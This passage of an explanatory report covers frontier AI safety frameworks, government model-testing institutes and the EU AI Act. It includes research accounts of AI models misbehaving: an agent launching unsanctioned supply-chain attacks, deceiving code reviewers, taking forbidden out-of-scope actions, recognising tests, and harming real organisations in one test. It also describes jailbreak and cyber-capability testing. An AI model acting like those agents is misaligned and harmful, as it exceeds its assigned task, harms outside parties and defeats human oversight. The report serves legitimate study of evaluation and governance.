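A frontier safety framework sets out what a developer will do if tests show that a model has dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The developer names a danger, such as a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. It then tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the developer must add safeguards against misuse, protect the model's weights better, or halt until it can. The weights need their own protection because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters.

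Using a capability threshold takes less information than a probabilistic risk assessment, because the developer has to find out only what the model can do, not how often criminals will try to misuse it. But two developers with the same threshold may accept very different levels of risk after safeguards, because a capability threshold doesn't define how much risk is acceptable.

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) grouped the required safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI followed with its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

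### The versions in force in December 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in May that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
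|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks; misaligned AI and automated AI research |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, with the board in some cases | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
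| If a safeguard is not ready | Executives may go ahead if they publish their reasons; Anthropic promises delay only in certain competitive situations | No release at the "High" level and no further development at "Critical", but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival does not match them | No broad release until the body approves a safety case |

Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so its framework would not stop the release of a model that helped criminals break into hospitals. The company's usage policy and other documents cover dangers it does not class as catastrophic.

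OpenAI loosened one rule and tightened others in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Now it may release a model with High capability if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The new rule is more realistic for a general-purpose model, because much of what helps a vaccine researcher would also help someone making a weapon. But the decision to release such a model now depends on the safeguards, and a critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that they work.

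Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas and raised one of its security standards. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement but calls the new governance section thin, because Google still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. All three companies share this weakness, since each writes its own thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, and decides whether its product has failed them.

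### One threshold, from test to release

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare specialist a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

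To check a new model against the lower threshold, a developer's testers might start with cheap written questions, then ask specialists how far the model's answers would take a beginner. In a more informative but much more expensive test, one group of novices uses the model and another uses only the internet, and the testers compare how well the two groups do on harmless substitutes for the dangerous work. The testers want a version of the model that does not refuse, because they need to know what it could do for someone who got past the refusals.

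Developers also have to draw out a model's best performance when they test it, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 Anthropic therefore stopped relying on fixed tests and began to require a positive argument that a model was well short of the threshold. In May 2025 it could no longer make that argument for Claude Opus 4, so it switched on stronger protections as a precaution.

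Those protections follow a plan with four layers. Access rules determine who gets which safeguards, so that a vetted laboratory can ask questions that a stranger cannot. Classifiers, AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, check requests and answers as the main model writes. A slower system examines the answers afterwards. Finally, staff look for new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its limits) and retrain the classifiers to catch them. Anthropic also planned to protect the weights by requiring more than one person to approve access and by planting fake weights that would expose an intruder.

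Red-teamers then attack these layers together. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method to find at least as much as all of them combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounty programmes it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April.

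The people who decide on release now have evidence about the model's abilities and its safeguards. OpenAI produces a separate report on each, according to the news site The Decoder. If the red-teamers have found a jailbreak that works every time, the developer can delay the release, restrict it to vetted customers or block a wider range of biology questions. The decision is harder if the jailbreak works only occasionally and takes an expert a week. Anthropic recommends that a developer show that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly" more likely to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't quantify "significantly", so two careful executives could read the same reports and disagree about whether a model meets that standard.

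### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would write such frameworks, and four more joined later. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company would publish its framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain how it would stay below them. If its safeguards could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy that model. These commitments went well beyond the White House promises. The signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States.

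The promise to publish is the easiest to check. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted published policies from twelve of the twenty signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among the signatories not on its list. Eight of the policies, covering fewer than half of the signatories, contained conditions for halting development, and only seven dealt with how to draw out a model's full abilities. Researchers have since scored in more detail how well companies kept their promises.

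Mistral, a French developer, rejects the assumption that the developer should set the limits. Responding to a critical report on safety pledges, it argued in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that businesses can build the controls they need into its open-weight models, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. Mistral has a point about secrecy, but a criminal who downloads the weights will not build in any controls, and the Seoul thresholds were meant for dangers of that kind.

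### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy. Until then it had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take on its own from the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

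Anthropic says the reason is a collective action problem. The danger to the public depends on every frontier developer, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused could also no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

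Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival near that level has good safeguards, it will match those safeguards before it continues. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing anyway.

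Anthropic replaced the old promise with new reporting duties. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals, and grades its progress against them. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals are just as dangerous, its chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. These duties give outsiders much more to read than the 2023 policy did, but they do not stop a release.

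The threshold for automated research soon tested the arrangement. One way to cross it is for automation to double the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, a single year would bring two years' progress:

9 × 9 = 81 times

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that a day earlier Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet it. The statements are compatible because the one to investors was about the direction of the company's research, while the earlier one was about a single model. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"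 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause if it lacked the safeguards for a new level. Under the 2026 policy, once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions, and its executives still decide whether to continue. Anthropic had also revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July, saying that the idea was hard to put into measurable terms.

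### The case against Anthropic

The strongest public attack came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They argue that the company warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first", and that it uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its interests. The Center's announcement mentioned the February decision to drop the unilateral pause, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026).

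The signatories include safety researchers, Nobel laureates, and people who want AI built as fast as possible. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. That number shows how widely people distrust the company, but not whether its safeguards are adequate. Anthropic's own documents confirm that it weakened the pledge. The word "quietly" is less fair, because Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite in a public post on the day it took effect. The statement also singles out Anthropic for racing, although its organisers say that rivals are doing the same. They say they chose Anthropic because it is the only one that presents itself as a safety company.

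After the February change, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, made a different criticism of the policy. She argued that Anthropic had focused from the start on distant catastrophes and neglected the harm that existing chatbots do.

Anthropic's chief executive came closest to a reply on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argues that it can also encourage its competitors to adopt better practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". As evidence, he describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian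 states might then build it first.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) that the company wanted time to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developer intends), and that no incident had forced the decision. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Nolan reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, and that the company was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

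The delay shows that a developer can slow down without having promised to, but it is no substitute for a promise, because Anthropic chose the length and can choose differently next time. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors did not react badly to the delay. However, one morning's trading, less than two weeks after the shares were first sold, is weak evidence of what a longer pause would cost.

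### Does stopping alone reduce the risk?

The benefit of pausing alone depends partly on the developer's lead. Suppose a careful developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival. If it pauses for six weeks, the next advance arrives six weeks later, and everyone has that much more time to prepare. If it pauses for six months, the rival catches up after two, so the world gains only two months and the rival leads for the other four. Amodei writes that American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". If so, the leading developer can pause briefly without losing its lead, but a longer pause delays the frontier by more than a few months only if others join it.

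It also depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one badly protected model. Once a rival offers the same ability without safeguards, the careful developer's pause prevents little misuse. Accidents work differently, because every developer that runs a powerful system adds its own chance of losing control. If three developers each had a 1% chance a year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one accident would be:

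1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

If one of the three developers stopped, the figure would fall to about 2%. The actual reduction could be smaller, because the developer most willing to stop is probably the most careful, and its customers and engineers might move to the other two and speed them up. Still, Anthropic's argument that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control.

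The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. There are some signs of this. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025), and Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise ten months later. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. All three companies now make some allowance for what their rivals do, though this doesn't prove that one company's change caused another's.

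Eleven other companies published safety policies after Anthropic did, and GovAI says these frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is better evidence for Amodei's case than his story about recruits. But it supports publishing a framework more than it supports staying among the leading developers, because Anthropic published its policy in 2023, when OpenAI had the best-known model.

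A conditional promise could break the cycle if each developer could check what the others were doing. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards applies only when it has strong evidence of them, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Inspectors with access to every frontier developer could supply that evidence, and the White House accord of 2026 encouraged companies to let them in.

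## 2023 to 2026: governments build institutes to test models

Government testers had been getting some of this access since late 2023. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit and founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The United States announced its own institute. Britain had encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before the summit, according to the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Outsiders can learn from a policy what a developer intends to test for, but they still have to trust the developer's account of the results.

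Governments also know things about attackers that developers don't. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute cited national security expertise as one reason for the state to run its own tests. Suppose intelligence officers know that terrorist groups have repeatedly failed at one step in making a weapon. A government tester can check whether a model helps with that step. A developer who doesn't know about those failures might spend weeks testing steps that any attacker could learn from a textbook.

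### New names and new aims

AISI changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Fourth progress report*. The government wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security, but AISI continued some work on wider social harm. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists later studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter.

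The American institute is part of NIST. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its agreements with developers now reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan, according to OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its name appears to have changed again, because in October 2026 AISI referred to its American partner as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. This fits the federal government's switch to the term "super intelligence", which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

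The two institutes also belong to a network with members in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It too has dropped "safety" from its name.

### How a government test works

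The institutes need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. AISI also has voluntary partnerships with developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI.

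Neither institute needs permission to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download it. In July 2026 they jointly tested one, Kimi K3, and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading American closed models.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists AISI's main testing areas as cybersecurity, the help models give with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people. In its first year, AISI gave priority to models likely to match or surpass the best in existence.

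To test whether a model is capable of a cyberattack, testers can start with hundreds of written questions that a computer scores automatically. These are quick, but a model that can describe a break-in may be unable to carry one out. Testers then give the model tools and a target. In a "capture the flag" exercise, it has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a whole simulated network in which the model has to link many such steps.

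OpenAI has described how AISI set up one of these tests. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. AISI let the agents download tools from the live internet, as a human attacker would, and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. Testers also have to decide how much computing power each attempt may use. AISI has found that raising this limit lets agents solve harder tasks, so a tester who stops early may miss something that a patient criminal would find.

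Red-teamers test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. They look mainly for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around the model's refusals for many harmful requests. Developers need both kinds of result because a highly capable model with strong safeguards may put the public in less danger than a weaker model that answers anyone.

AISI tells the developer about the weaknesses it finds, so the developer can fix them before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The developer still decides whether to release the model, even if the government's testers think it is unsafe.

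AISI published little in its first two years. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that AISI would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass. AISI and its US counterpart made exceptions late in 2024, when they announced joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has published much more since December 2025.

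### What the tests found

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of results. By then the institute had tested more than 30 models, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some tests covered skills that a model would need to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power or passing an identity check. Success on simplified versions of these tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI still thought it unlikely that a model could copy itself in the real world at that time. A model that can do each step in a laboratory might still fail to do them all in a row while somebody tries to stop it.

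AISI's red-teamers found universal jailbreaks in every frontier model they tested, though some newer safeguards, particularly those against biological misuse, took far more time and expertise to defeat. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that protection varied between companies. Layered defences were worth having because most criminals have less skill and patience than a government red team, but no developer could assume its safeguards would stop a determined expert.

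In a later study, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open-weight models that anyone can download, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A developer that guards a capable model well therefore gives hospitals and water utilities perhaps half a year to repair their systems.

The most detailed results concern OpenAI's models in late 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would attack targets outside its assigned task. Testers asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Another AI model simulated every system and person involved, so Astra could not cause real harm. In a typical attack, Astra wrote malicious code for an outside software project and tried to deceive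 the people reviewing it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because malicious code added to a real project could reach everyone who uses that software.

Astra ran supply-chain attacks much more often than earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports that clearer instructions reduced the attacks. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack, AISI told the model that anything not listed was out of scope, and full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Astra also often asked for permission first. The simulation always replied with an automated message telling it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as a yes. A human supervisor could have said no, but many companies use agents so that nobody has to answer such requests.

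On 1 December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), in which the target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Many cyber ranges contain a deliberate weakness for the model to find. AISI planted none in Zero Energy and had the network's security design reviewed, so a model had to find its own way in.

| Model | Simulations with a full supply-chain attack | Zero Energy runs completed |
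|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None, on a smaller set of tests | Not included |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 11; a technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not included | 12 of 12 |

The figures for the two older models on Zero Energy come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result doesn't show that Astra could break into any company. But these conditions don't explain the difference between the models, and a jump from no successes to almost unbroken success is hard to dismiss. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations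 to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

### How much a result proves

AISI ran both tests with the safeguards off, as developers do when they test for dangerous abilities, and it warns that the Zero Energy results do not reflect how the model performs in public use. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which AISI says may explain some of Astra's behaviour in the simulations. A model that thinks its surroundings are not real might attack more freely, and one that thinks it is being graded might behave better than usual, so the true rate of attacks could be higher or lower than 29.2%. Realistic test environments are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sealed environments had identified the institute by name, despite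 measures to prevent this.

Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. AISI defines cheating as taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach a goal. Every model in its cyber tests tried this in some runs, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Testers who check only whether the model retrieved the flag can mistake cheating for skill. AISI has released software that helps testers review each step an agent took, which is slower than counting flags but much more informative.

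No number of failed attempts can prove that a danger is absent, just as 300 clean nights could not prove the water agent safe. If a model tried a range 12 times and never got in, the testers could say with 95% confidence only that its success rate was below about 22%. If the rate were 22%, an attacker who spent $500 on ten independent attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. More runs make the estimate more precise, but they don't test what the model could do with better tools or a trick that nobody has tried yet.

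The time available before release limits how many runs testers can do. Twelve five-hour runs fit into a few days, but a trial that compares novices with and without a model's help can take months. The public may also learn the results only after release. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model's protections as significantly stronger. AISI had tested the model before its release but published its simulations on 28 September, 25 days after the release.

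Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, agents in a cyber test run by the AI Security Institute (AISI) acted against real people and organisations. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes that AISI made before resuming most of its work: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs them.

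### Advice without compulsion

On 12 October 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) turned from its own practices to those of developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It argues that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. AISI considers new practices and controls most urgent for risks that now emerge earlier, during development. Testing a model shortly before release is too late for these risks, because the developer may already have used it for months in its own research.

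One practice at that stage is monitoring, which lets people see what an agent is doing and stop unauthorised actions, either themselves or through an automatic safeguard. However, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring methods could become less effective as AI systems develop.

AISI wrote in October that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It hopes they will help it develop good practice, which could later inform formal standards. One argument for this approach is that the methods are so new that a law passed today might oblige every developer to use a monitoring technique that stops working next year. Engineers at a frontier developer may also speak more openly to an adviser than to an inspector who can fine them. But careless developers are the most likely to ignore advice, and AISI has no legal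 power to compel anyone.

The weakness of that position became obvious in September, when press reports suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new models from AISI. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this would have been Anthropic's second refusal within a month. OpenAI continued to cooperate, because AISI could hardly have tested GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards unless the company had helped. But AISI still needs developers' permission to test their models, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. AISI published the Astra results, which suggests that it has resisted this pressure so far, though outsiders can't tell what it chose not to publish.

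*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised AISI's work but concluded that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor action when the government and a company disagree about safety. It listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, and said that a government accountable to Parliament must decide which risks society should accept. Politicians in several countries proposed compulsory testing in autumn 2026, and the European Union had already given itself the power to evaluate models without a developer's consent.

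## 2024 to 2026: the European Union puts risk management into law

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, gives the European Union the power to evaluate a model without its developer's consent. The Act covers any firm that supplies AI in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters. Legislators modelled much of it on EU product safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a lift must show that the product meets set requirements before selling it. They planned to phase in all the Act's duties by August 2027, but in 2026 they postponed the ones that matter most for AI used in hospitals, workplaces and public services.

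### Tiers of use

The Act sorts AI systems into tiers according to what people use them for.

| Tier | Examples | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Scoring people unfairly on their behaviour; exploiting vulnerable people | Do not sell or use | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk | Safety components in the water supply; software that ranks job applicants; AI in many medical devices | Manage the risks, keep records, allow human oversight and show conformity before sale | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products |
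| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, and label its output | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | Spam filters | Almost nothing specific | Not applicable |

A system can belong to more than one tier. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, is high-risk and also has to tell them that it is a machine.

In December 2026 a ban took effect on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of people without their consent. The ban came from an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A developer breaks the rule if it sells a system meant for such images, or if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. The developer of an ordinary image generator can therefore comply by filtering requests and fixing the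 gaps that users find, which makes the ban partly a duty to manage risk.

### Article 9: risk management for high-risk systems

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in EU law) to manage the system's risks continuously throughout its life. Suppose a firm builds a chlorine-dosing agent on a rented model and sells it to waterworks across Europe. The agent would probably count as high-risk if its stated purpose is to keep the water safe. The Digital Omnibus removed software meant solely for purposes such as efficiency or automation from this category. Because the developer states the purpose, the firm might be tempted to describe the agent as a way to save electricity.

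The firm first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when waterworks use the agent as intended. Risks to its own profits don't count, so Article 9's meaning of "risk" is closer to the safety engineers' definition in Guide 51 than to the one in ISO 31000. But Article 9 goes further than Guide 51 by including fundamental rights, so the developer of a hiring tool, for example, must also treat discrimination as a risk.

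Next, the firm estimates and evaluates the risks, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a night operator approving every request without reading it. Once the agent is on the market, the firm has to add what it learns from customers. For example, if records from 40 waterworks show that the chlorine sensors drift in frost, the firm must reopen its assessment.

The firm then chooses safeguards in a set order. It must first eliminate or reduce each risk through the agent's design, as far as technically feasible, so it can't rely on a warning in the manual if it could have built in a dose limiter. For risks it can't eliminate, it adds controls such as alarms. It also gives the waterworks the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

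The risk that remains from each hazard must be acceptable, and so must the total remaining risk. Before selling the agent, the firm must set measures and probability thresholds and then test the agent against them. It must also consider whether the agent is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. For an agent used at a waterworks, those groups would include dialysis patients.

Article 9's phrase "as far as technically feasible" is demanding because the clause doesn't mention cost. Under the British ALARP test, by contrast, an employer can refuse a safeguard whose cost is grossly out of proportion to its benefit. Another clause of Article 9 limits the duty to risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. How far the two tests differ in practice will depend on the first cases that regulators and courts decide.

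The Act also leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer, as NIST did in its framework, but the developer must document its reasoning and show it to an authority on demand. For water supply and most other uses on the Act's list, the developer itself checks that its system meets the legal requirements, without an outside auditor. This check is called a conformity assessment. Many medical devices already need approval from an outside body, which will check the AI requirements at the same time.

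### Article 55: the most capable models

Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, because a model that can draft letters, write code and answer medical questions can't be classified by a single use. In 2025 the Commission, the EU's executive, defined them as models that can generate language and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (individual calculations) to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of all such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

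If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". This means a large-scale danger that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens would fall just below the threshold:

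6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴

With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption would apply.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is harmless despite the amount of computing, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold but just as capable. The Act needs this flexibility because computing power is a crude measure of danger. The two models in the example would have almost the same abilities, and as training methods improve, the same abilities require less computing. The threshold is useful because a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, when there is no model to test.

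Article 55 gives the developers of these models four further duties, according to a summary by Nemko, a product testing company. They must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, or red-teaming, which developers had voluntarily promised at the White House in 2023.

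### The Code of Practice

Article 55 gives engineers little detail to work from, so on 10 July 2025 the Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers, researchers and campaign groups. It has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security only for those with systemic risk.

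| Duty in Article 55 | Main tasks in the Code |
|---|---|
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Write a safety and security framework and review it at least once a year; define risk tiers; decide whether each risk is acceptable before going ahead |
| Evaluate the model | Test its abilities and safeguards; bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions; send the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release |
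| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 days if the model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Secure the model | Say which attackers the security must withstand; protect the weights from outsiders and disloyal staff |

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. If the chlorine agent disrupted a city's water supply, the developer of the underlying model would have two days from learning of the model's involvement to send its first report. The waterworks and the firm that built the agent would probably know first, so a prompt report would depend on them telling the developer.

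The chapter resembles the frontier safety frameworks that developers had already written, but it gives developers less choice about which dangers to assess. Every signatory has to assess four, even if its own policy doesn't mention them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For example, Anthropic sets no threshold for cyberattacks in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it still has to assess them under the Code.

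Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise still applied to Anthropic after it dropped its own unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026. But each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can question lenient criteria, but the Code sets no limit to compare them with.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories. The European Commission has since said that most of the developers concerned have signed the Code and are carrying it out. A developer that doesn't sign has the same four duties and must show in some other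 way that it meets them.

### How a standard gains legal force

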